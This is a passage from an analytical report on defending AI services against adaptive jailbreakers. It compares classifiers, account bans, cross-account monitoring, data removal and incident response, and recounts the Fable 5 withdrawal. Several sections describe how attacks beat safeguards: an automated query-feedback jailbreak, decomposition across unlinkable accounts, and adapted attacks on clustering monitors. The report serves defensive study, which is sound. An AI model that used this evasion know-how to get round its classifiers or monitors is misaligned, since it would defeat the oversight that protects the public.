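If AI speeds up both sides equally, the share of time that an opponent has a working bypass doesn't change. With B at 30 days and R at 10, that share is 25%, spread over about nine ten-day periods a year. If both numbers halve, it is still 25%, but spread over about 18 five-day periods. That is worse for an opponent who needs an uninterrupted week to carry out an attack, but it gives twice as many opportunities to one who needs only an afternoon, or to a distillation operator who can redirect huge amounts of traffic within a day.

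AI is unlikely to speed up every stage equally, and detection may improve the least because a successful jailbreak can look like an ordinary conversation. Suppose detection takes 9 of the 10 days in R and repair takes one. Making repairs instant would lower the opponent's share from 25% to 23%, while halving detection time would lower it to about 15%. If AI made repairs instant but also halved the opponent's search to 15 days, the share would rise to about 38%.

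## Which designs hold up against adaptation?

Opponents eventually get past most safeguards if they can keep trying, so a fair comparison of designs has to include how much effort, money and risk each success takes. *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, an article from the American advocacy group ARI, describes the goal of security as making attacks so difficult, expensive or risky that adversaries avoid them or fail. Safeguards also burden honest users, and some designs are much easier than others to change once an opponent has found a way around them.

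### Classifiers on requests and answers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the best-documented safeguards on any AI service. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. Its "constitution" is a set of plain-English rules that list permitted and forbidden topics. For example, they allow explanations of household chemicals and forbid help with purifying restricted ones. A language model generates requests and answers that fit each rule, and software then varies them, such as by translating them or adding known jailbreaks. Engineers train two classifiers on the results. One checks each request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

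Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and told them how it was built. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, though the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, far too much for a commercial product.

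A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked more than 95% of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, compared with 14% for the model alone, but these tests did not include people trying to break it. The long human test was therefore done on a different system from the one with tolerable increases in refusals and computing costs.

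Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, largely closed that gap. They first had the system judge each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless only when read alone. This took more computation, so they added a lightweight first check that sends only suspicious conversations to a larger classifier. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a small calculation on the protected model's internal activity. In the table, a bypass is serious if it extracted answers to more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

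| System | Computing cost, with the oldest set at 100 | Ordinary requests refused | Serious bypasses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Request and answer judged together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

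Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The system would refuse about 500 requests a day on a service that receives a million. Testers found too few serious bypasses in the last three systems for the rates to show which is strongest. Paid testers also found no fully universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside that programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

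Bypassing a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two known bypasses on a difficult science test, and the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. The large gap suggests that a skilled adversary could find bypasses that reduce accuracy less.

### The safety margin

A classifier that starts blocking exactly where requests become dangerous has no safety margin, so even a small underestimate can let a dangerous request through. Suppose it scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and real danger starts at 80. An opponent then finds a wording that lowers any score by 15 points. If the classifier blocks scores of 80 or more, this wording lets through every request that would otherwise score 80 to 94. If it blocks scores of 60 or more, a request that would otherwise score 80 still scores 65 and is blocked. Only requests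 that would otherwise score 60 to 74 get through, and those are probably harmless. A wording that lowers scores by 40 points would still get dangerous requests past the lower threshold.

Anthropic gave Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a much larger margin than at any earlier launch, and doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before release. On 30 June it classed all the jailbreaks reported so far as minor, but the model had then been available for only about three days.

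Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Only one, a distillation case, involved Fable or the closely related Mythos models. This is what we would expect if the safeguards worked, but it is weak evidence. Fable 5 was available for only about two months of that period, Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and undetected misuse is missing.

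The safety margin inconveniences honest users, especially in fields where harmful and harmless requests look alike. The 85% drop in diverted requests after Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier suggests that the original version had diverted many harmless ones. An opponent can look for a stronger bypass, or wait for the company to shrink the margin in response to customer complaints.

### Account bans

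The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack, announced in February 2026, that beat Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for about $330. The attack used roughly 660,000 queries, and the only feedback it received was whether the classifier had blocked each one. It raised the average score on a set of harmful biology questions from 0% to 25.5%, and basic prompting techniques raised the score further, to 68%. Developing the attack took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The attack also beat OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added countermeasures.

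The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans. The provider would probably have closed an ordinary account after so many blocked requests.

Suppose a classifier blocks each attempt with probability 0.95, independently of the others, and three blocks close an account. All three attempts fail with probability 0.95^3, or about 86%, so about 14% of accounts succeed and the opponent needs about seven accounts on average. Without bans, the opponent would need an average of 20 attempts, but could make them all from one account and might spend nothing but time. With bans, the opponent has to keep buying accounts. If a new account costs $2, an average success costs about $14, but if each account needs a convincing false identity worth $500, it costs about $3,500.

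Closing accounts after repeated blocks hinders automated attacks more because they need so many attempts. If the classifier had blocked half of the institute's 660,000 queries, a limit of three blocks per account would have closed 110,000 accounts. Even at $1 each, those accounts would have cost over 300 times as much as the queries.

Bans can also affect honest users. Someone who sends ten requests a day and has 0.05% of them wrongly blocked will average nearly two blocks a year. If blocks never expired, about 28% of such users would reach three within a year and lose their accounts. If the count restarted every month, only about one in 2,000 would lose an account in any given month, but opponents could then be blocked twice a month on each account without losing it.

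Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026, up from the 1.45 million Anthropic reported for the previous six months. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same half, and the company reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of appeals, compared with 3% in the previous period. Reversals were still well under 1% of all bans, but that figure leaves out honest people who did not appeal. Many of the banned accounts may also have been fakes whose owners had no reason to appeal.

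Enforcement can also reduce a provider's revenue. Anthropic estimated in a securities filing that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). A company under financial pressure would have a reason to enforce its rules less strictly.

### Monitoring across accounts

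An opponent with many accounts can divide a harmful task so that no single account looks suspicious. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to detect this. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then groups the request with similar ones from other users. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model examines the whole group. About 99% of requests go through with almost no extra delay.

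Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. It caught 65.8% of the divided attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At the same false positive rate, a monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 55%. When the ratio was ten to one, both monitors did better, and the advantage of grouping conversations was similar. But that advantage shrinks when the volume of harmless traffic is very large, as it would be on a popular service.

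Six people who could see exactly how the monitor worked then attacked it for two months. They found ways to delay its review and to cause false positives, and the developers changed the design in response. The monitor also unexpectedly caught many people developing jailbreaks, because they often reuse variations of the same text under different accounts.

About six months later, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues tested a monitor of this design against automated jailbreaks (*Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, 2026). The monitor cut the success rate of the UK institute's attack from 77% to zero, but attacks that the team adapted to it succeeded up to 100% of the time. Some of these attacks could use as many as 250,000 queries for each harmful request, and the simulated defender couldn't ban anyone because it had no account information. The result shows that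 grouping requests isn't enough by itself, but the study didn't test how well the monitor would work alongside bans.

Monitors are weakest against an opponent who can freely open new accounts that can't be linked to each other. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) consider harmful tasks made up of pieces that honest people also request. They prove that if the opponent can retry and learn from each refusal, no monitor in their model can reliably stop the attack while refusing few honest requests. They also tested ten monitoring policies on 91 tasks. On types of task that were new to the policies, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and every time within two attempts.

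That model covers only what a provider can infer from requests and their accompanying account records. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable identity checks, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers. Any of these would give the provider information or leverage that it can't get by reading requests more carefully.

Monitoring for distillation has similar problems. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) advises providers to expect about twice as many false alarms as they planned for. It also found that every detector tested became much less effective if a campaign grew slowly while the provider was still collecting examples of normal traffic, because the detector learned to treat the campaign as normal. The study recommends keeping a fixed set of older examples alongside the recent ones.

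### Limits outside the model

Some limits hold even when an opponent fools the model, because they don't depend on its judgment. An AI assistant without permission to open the payroll files can't reveal salaries from them, even after a jailbreak. A drone with fuel for 20 kilometres can't reach a town 50 kilometres away, even if it misidentifies something there as a target. The opponent has to defeat the limit itself, perhaps by stealing the login of someone who can open the payroll files.

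Using several checks can make that theft less useful. In ARI's example, a stolen password isn't enough because the system also checks the person's device, network and level of clearance. But these checks must be independent of each other. Someone who steals an employee's unlocked laptop may pass the device and network checks at once.

Anthropic also limits access to some models. Claude Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. At launch, only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. The attackers in the Talos logs could often get help just by claiming they had permission, but to try that on Mythos 5 they would have needed access to a partner's account. The limit also keeps out honest researchers the company doesn't know.

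Identity checks can extend this approach to ordinary customers. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* says Anthropic reportedly asks for identification, including government documents, when it flags an account as suspicious. Checking only flagged accounts protects most customers' privacy but misses opponents whose accounts look normal. Opponents can also use stolen documents, pay a real person to open an account, or take over a customer's existing one. Each of these usually takes more money or effort than getting another email address.

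Tighter limits often make a system less useful. An assistant that can't send email won't leak anything by email, but its owner has to send every message. Permissions work best when the owner can predict what the job requires and grant only that.

### Secret checks

Secrecy is easy to introduce, but an opponent can often work out a hidden rule from its effects. The UK institute's attack required only feedback on whether the classifier had blocked each query. Hiding refusals would remove that signal but also confuse honest users. After criticism of Fable 5's hidden safeguard, Anthropic said it would tell people when it rejected or downgraded a request (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

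Cryptographers have long distrusted designs that depend on secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can replace a stolen key much faster than a whole cipher. The same reasoning favours random checks, where an opponent may know the odds of a check but not the result of the next draw. It also makes the test of the first Constitutional Classifiers more convincing, because the testers knew how the system was built.

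Secrecy can still delay attackers when added to a sound design. Sharma and colleagues left some details of their classifiers out of the paper, and the UK institute withheld parts of its attack. But an owner who relies on secrecy may skip the outside testing that would reveal a weak design.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data, so that the model never learns it and a jailbreak can't extract it. The UK AI Security Institute describes early evidence that this can prevent harmful abilities while preserving benign ones, but says it is unclear how precise and effective the technique can be in practice.

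*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) suggests that filtering harmful documents out of training data may work better against complex abilities, such as help with developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Developers also struggle to find every harmful document in a huge dataset. In cybersecurity, filtering could remove too much, because the coding skills that help attackers also make a model valuable to programmers.

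An opponent can supply some of the missing knowledge by giving the model documents to read or by training it further. This takes more expertise than writing a jailbreak, and the opponent has to find the material first. But the developer can't correct a mistake quickly, because removing more knowledge usually means training a new model.

### The hard case of open-weight models

Most of these designs need an owner who controls users' access to the model. Once people can download a model, they can switch off its classifiers, and the owner can't ban them from using it. The UK AI Security Institute says basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. These problems have already contributed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

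Data removal is more promising here because the model lacks the removed knowledge until someone puts it back, but it has to work against people who can study and retrain the model privately for as long as they like. Controls outside the model also remain. A model can't supply a restricted chemical, for example, so a supplier that checks its buyers can still stop someone who has the instructions. A purely digital crime may have no such checkpoint.

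Open-weight models also have benefits. Bengio and colleagues mention transparency and wider access for researchers, including security researchers. The case for keeping a model closed is therefore strongest when the model has a dangerous ability that data removal can't reliably prevent and that opponents can't get elsewhere.

### Defence in depth and shared weaknesses

Every design has weaknesses, so AI companies combine several designs. This approach, called defence in depth, puts different safeguards in series so that one can stop what another misses. Bengio and colleagues describe layers that begin with training, continue with classifiers and monitoring, and end with society's ability to withstand harm.

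Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added by replaying a sample of their testers' prompts. A model trained to refuse harmful requests still gave harmful answers to about 14% of these prompts. Adding the classifier on requests cut this to 2%, and adding the classifier on answers cut it to 0.5%. As with other fixed tests, these rates could be higher against someone who had studied all the layers together.

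If three layers each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. Suppose instead that half of each layer's misses come from the same 5% of attacks, which exploit a weakness all three layers share. Each layer still misses 10%, but about 5% of attacks get past all three, 50 times as many as before. An opponent who discovers the shared weakness will use only those attacks, and nearly all of them will get through.

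Layers of defense are likely to share weaknesses when a company builds them all from similar models and data. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also blocked more attacks than combining the two classifiers, and it used less compute. By contrast, the changes that Sabolić and colleagues designed to fool the group monitor probably also helped their attacks get past the classifier that judged single queries.

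Layers can also fail because of an ordinary software bug. During the first test of Constitutional Classifiers, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Investigators found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answer, but a bug in the surrounding software let text keep reaching the user for a short time afterwards.

Making a model more capable doesn't by itself strengthen the layers that protect it. In the public competition that Davies described, models' scores on a science test barely predicted how well they resisted attack (R² = 0.097). The UK AI Security Institute concludes that the effort and resources put into safeguards matter more than the model's capability. It bases this on its work with companies, but its report doesn't compare their spending.

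That finding concerns a model's general ability, not the size of its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers trained on more data caught more attacks at the same false positive rate. A company can therefore buy better protection, but only by spending on the safeguards themselves.

The times in the table are rough estimates for a hosted service or a new piece of equipment. They don't cover copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

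| Design | What the opponent must spend | What honest users lose | How quickly the owner can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer classifiers | Many hours of expert work, or hundreds of thousands of automated queries | Less than 0.1% of requests in the newer systems, but more on sensitive subjects | Days or weeks |
| Safety margin | Enough effort to find a stronger bypass, since a minor one gains little | Many harmless answers on subjects close to dangerous ones | Quick to widen; narrowing Fable 5's biology classifier took about two months |
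| Account bans | A new account after every few blocks | Some accounts, and the time to appeal | Hours or days |
| Monitoring across accounts | Many accounts, and work to make related requests look unrelated | Some privacy, and probably more refusals | Days or weeks |
| Permissions and identity checks | Stolen logins, false documents or an insider | Convenience, privacy and sometimes access | Minutes for a permission; weeks or months for an identity system |
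| Physical limits | Different equipment or another route to the target | Range or useful functions | Months or years |
| Secret checks | Enough observation to work out the rule | A clear reason for a refusal or a worse answer | Hours or days |
| Data removal | Expertise, and a source for the missing knowledge | Help with related legitimate work | Months, for a new model |
| Defence in depth | A bypass for each layer, or one weakness they all share | The combined costs of the layers | One layer at a time |

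## How should an organisation prepare for a safeguard to fail?

Opponents can get past every kind of safeguard, so an owner also needs a plan for when that happens. Finkel similarly advises armies to prepare to recover from surprise. Preparation starts before launch, with tests against people who adapt. After launch, the owner has to notice a failure, judge how serious it is, repair it, keep operating safely in the meantime, and learn enough to do better next time.

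### Testing against opponents who adapt

The US military requires such tests for autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Scharre (2023), of the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that an earlier version used the stricter word "ensure". No test could ensure this, since testers can't try countermeasures that nobody has invented yet.

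The directive's definition of failure covers malfunctions and human error as well as jamming, decoys and other enemy action. That should make it harder for a safety office and a security office to both overlook the same weakness, the problem Kapusta and colleagues described.

Senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions for some defensive and non-lethal systems. A modified version needs new approval if the military expects it to face substantially different countermeasures. An enemy can also change its methods while the weapon stays the same, as Russia did when it painted stripes on its trucks. The directive therefore requires the weapon's owner to watch for changes that call for more testing.

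Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms with new data, so the military measures the speed of repair before anyone depends on it. An AI company could do the same by staging a bypass of a safeguard before launch and timing how long its staff take to detect it, fix it and check the fix.

These requirements may have changed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to be reviewed every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan called for more modest changes to the directive's definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has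 issued a new text.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, even when a separate drone carries out the attack. This broader definition would matter for testing because an opponent can mislead the software without touching the drone.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Anthropic also reported that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. But the company and the US government had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was, and their disagreement took the model offline three days after its release.

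The table combines Anthropic's account with the reporting in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Times are US Eastern.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells administration officials that its researchers have found a bypass |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
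| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:30 p.m. | The White House sends a letter imposing export controls |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier |

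At least five other companies called officials on the Thursday evening or Friday morning. The export controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States. Many of Anthropic's employees were foreign-born and needed the models for their work. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

The government treated the bypass as a national security threat and, according to CNAS, called its source a "highly credible trusted partner". A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the controls by fixing the problem or pausing access. An official also said other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they were less capable than Mythos.

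Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, thought the response was far out of proportion to what the researchers had found. She had read Amazon's report, which Anthropic had shared, and said the researchers had asked the sort of questions that people defending their own software would ask. Someone else familiar with the events called the result "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would now be afraid to release a powerful model without the government's approval.

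In Anthropic's later tests, even its small Haiku 4.5 model could reproduce the exploit, which supports Moussouris's view of the bypass's danger. If the tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived attackers of nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic published that result more than two weeks later. On the Friday, officials had Amazon's warning and Anthropic's assurances, and they couldn't rule out that the same technique would produce something worse. Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of the bypass.

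A neutral tester with Amazon's prompts could probably have run them on weaker models within hours. CNAS wants the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process for checking reported attacks. They would reproduce each one, try variations, test it on other companies' models and then advise on a response. In June the government chose a response before anyone had completed those steps.

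Anthropic restored access partly by using a classifier that blocked over 99% of these attempts. The classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests, so it blocked more of the help that honest programmers wanted. By Anthropic's own account, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work.

### Scoring a bypass

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it developed with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Grades are based on four criteria and run from CJS-0 (no real concern) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

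| Criterion | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools can already do the same |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | The technique works on the first or second try | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
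| Discoverability | The technique is already public | Finding it takes months, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic can raise that level, for example when attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one, but can't lower it.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a famous software flaw from December 2021, as its example of how a jailbreak's score can fall. A jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw today has a capability gain of zero, so the scoring stops there and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, even if it is public and works on the first try.

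If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon bypass would also score zero or close to it for capability gain. Anthropic benefits from that conclusion, but the scale would have helped both sides on 12 June. They would have known to start by comparing Fable 5 with other available models, and a clear result could have settled much of the argument.

The comparison with other models can also leave companies with no reason to repair their own. Suppose three companies' models can each be jailbroken to find the same dangerous flaw. Under the rules, each company could score its own jailbreak as zero because attackers could use either of the other two models. An outside assessor could avoid this by grading the three jailbreaks together.

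Scores can also go out of date. A secret jailbreak's discoverability score would go from zero to the maximum the day somebody posted it online. A company therefore has to reconsider old scores, especially for weaknesses it decided not to fix.

CNAS proposes a similar scale but adds depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a conversation or a long task by an AI agent. Depth matters for hacking because a serious attack usually takes many steps. CNAS also wants the response to depend on the grade. A company might repair a minor bypass while keeping the model available, require identity checks for a worse one, and cut off public access only in the most serious cases.

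### Bounties and reporting channels

Most researchers who find a bypass can't telephone senior officials about it, as Amazon could. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that people who find dangerous jailbreaks often have no safe and reliable way to report them. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to AI companies, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for their developers.

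OpenAI and Anthropic pay bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The companies grade each report by criteria the researcher can't see, and the researcher can't publish a finding without permission. Anthropic restricts publication even of jailbreaks it has already fixed. The agreements may also prevent researchers from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

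Anthropic's newer programme for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open but pays nothing. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement. They can also tell other affected companies, and can publish the finding once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the programmes to political pressure after the June withdrawal, not to a difference in danger.

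Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. It relies on feedback buttons in its products, but users can't use those buttons to describe a method, and Google doesn't promise to reply. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted screenshots of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response.

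Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering reports, because a written record of a known risk could help someone who later sues. They don't show that any company ignored a report for this reason, and an overworked safety team could also leave reports unanswered.

Some secrecy is justified, since publishing a working jailbreak for weapons information could help an attacker before the company fixes the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and want narrower confidentiality agreements that would cover the full prompts and harmful answers. Researchers could still warn governments and other affected companies, and could describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed.

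They also propose an independent clearinghouse, modelled on a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, alert every affected company and pay the finder from a shared fund. It would also publish how long repairs took, which would help fill the gap in the evidence. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the existing centre.

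The comparison with software has limits, because a good patch usually closes a software flaw, but blocking a jailbreak may leave variations that still work. Even a general description of the jailbreak could then help someone find one of them. A clearinghouse with a large store of working jailbreaks would also be an attractive target for a foreign intelligence service. The AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, produced with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explores how far the methods used for software can help.

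### Using the adaptation buffer

The adaptation buffer is the time defenders have before malicious people can practically use a dangerous ability, either by getting past the safeguards or by switching to an unguarded model. This time is most valuable if defenders use it to make the ability less harmful.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals run software that a new model could break into. The buffer lasts T months, defenders start work after s months, and they then secure r hospitals a month. The number they secure in time is:

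r × (T − s)

If a safeguard delays attacks on hospitals by six months and defenders start at once, securing 100 hospitals a month, they protect 600. If they start two months late, they protect 400. If they start at once but secure only 20 a month, they protect 120. Each extra month that the safeguard holds lets them protect another 100 hospitals at the faster rate but only 20 at the slower one. If nobody is securing hospitals, the safeguard only postpones the attacks.

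Defenders therefore have to begin work they can finish in time. They can often install a software patch within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine may take longer than the buffer. An AI company can warn the makers of vulnerable software before releasing a model that could find the flaws, but it can't repair a hospital's computers. Governments can pay for repairs and help the organisations that attackers are most likely to target.

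Trusted partners used Mythos 5, the less restricted model, for defensive work in an attempt to use this time to prepare for attacks. The suspension in June stopped that work. Some American partners regained access after two weeks and others waited longer, but work on rival models could continue. The government's attempt to prevent attacks therefore also used up some of the time defenders had to prepare for them. If the partners had been securing 100 systems a month, the first two weeks alone would have left nearly 50 unprotected.

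### Spare capacity, authority and fallbacks

SCSP's *Adaptation War*, a think tank report on what other countries can learn from Ukraine, recommends shortening the time between recognising a problem and getting the solution to everyone who needs it. Part of that time is spent waiting for someone to be free, so a team that is almost always busy responds slowly to bypasses, though it may look efficient. Suppose a company's repair team can handle an average of ten reports a week. If an average of nine arrive, the team is busy 90% of the time, and the average time from report to repair is one week under a standard queueing model in which both arrivals and repair times vary randomly. If an average of five arrive, it falls to one working day.

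Anthropic moved people from other teams to provide the extra staff for Fable 5's safeguards. An organisation can prepare for such moves by training people in advance and deciding which of their usual tasks can wait. Tattar's preference for flexible organisations over constant innovation is another reason to keep a reserve of trained staff.

A quick repair also requires someone with the authority to make it, because waiting for the chief executive's approval gives opponents more time to use the bypass. SCSP wants lower-level leaders to have that authority, with links between them so that lessons spread. At an AI company, an engineer on the night shift might be allowed to tighten a classifier or switch off one feature, within limits managers set beforehand.

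The Pentagon is trying to build adaptation into a new Autonomous Warfare Command, whose official mission includes the phrase "operationalize adaptation". Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 2027. The command still has no permanent commander and needs Congress to authorise it, though the defence secretary can delegate some existing powers to it if Congress doesn't act.

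A fallback is what a system does when it can't work normally. Under the 2023 directive, an autonomous weapon that can't complete an attack within the intended time and area must stop, or request operator input before continuing. If jamming has cut the radio link, it can't reach the operator, so it has to stop. Troops who depend on the weapon need to have practised fighting without it.

Fable 5 had a fallback for individual blocked requests but no comparable way to separate groups of users, so an order about foreign nationals shut everyone out. Few people would have predicted that order, but Anthropic could still have used a rehearsal to find out which users, regions and features it could switch off separately.

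Opponents may also try to trigger the fallback. If an alarming report is enough to take a model offline, a hostile state or a competitor has a reason to send one. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had little obvious reason to do this, but others might, so an owner should be able to check a report quickly. The fallback should also let honest users keep most of the service.

Finally, an organisation should study how its opponents learn. SCSP warns that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea now share military lessons, so a method that works for one of them may soon appear elsewhere. Jailbreaks can spread similarly, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members to use them. After each bypass, an AI company could record where the method came from, how quickly others adopted it and what attackers tried after the fix. CNAS recommends that government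 meet monthly with AI companies to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead.

### Fast repairs and proper testing

One objection to this speed is that a rushed change may not be properly tested. Gallego (2026), a US senator, raised this concern in a letter about the 90-day revision of Directive 3000.09, asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or put weapons into service faster. According to DefenseScoop, Gallego also warned that a foreign adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into harming allies or civilians. An allied government could respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces.

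The 2023 directive covers part of this preparation. It requires tests after every change, using automated tools where possible, to confirm that critical safety features still work. New ways of operating need additional tests, and deeper changes may require a new trial of the whole system. An organisation can prepare many of these tests in advance, so a small repair doesn't have to wait for someone to design them. In an urgent case, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior approvals, but the testing requirements still apply.

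Tests mostly catch failures that someone has anticipated, so the right speed for changing a safeguard also depends on how much harm an undiscovered mistake would do. If an AI company tightens a classifier too far, honest users lose some answers until engineers reverse the change, but loosening it could let through dangerous help that nobody can take back. The company can therefore tighten quickly and loosen slowly, and set emergency restrictions to expire unless later tests support them. This rule is harder to apply to weapons, because a recogniser that misses threats can endanger the troops it protects, while one that mistakes civilians for threats can get them killed.

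SCSP wants military leaders to tolerate more failure so that their forces learn faster. Tolerating failure is much easier to defend on a test range than in combat. An AI company can get some of the same benefit by trying a repair on a small share of its traffic. With a million requests a day, a 1% trial covers 10,000. If the repair raised wrongful refusals from 0.05% to 0.5%, engineers would see about 50 on the first day instead of five. But the other 99% of traffic would remain open to the bypass during the trial. If the bypass is severe, the company would do better to apply the repair to all traffic at once and measure wrongful refusals afterwards.
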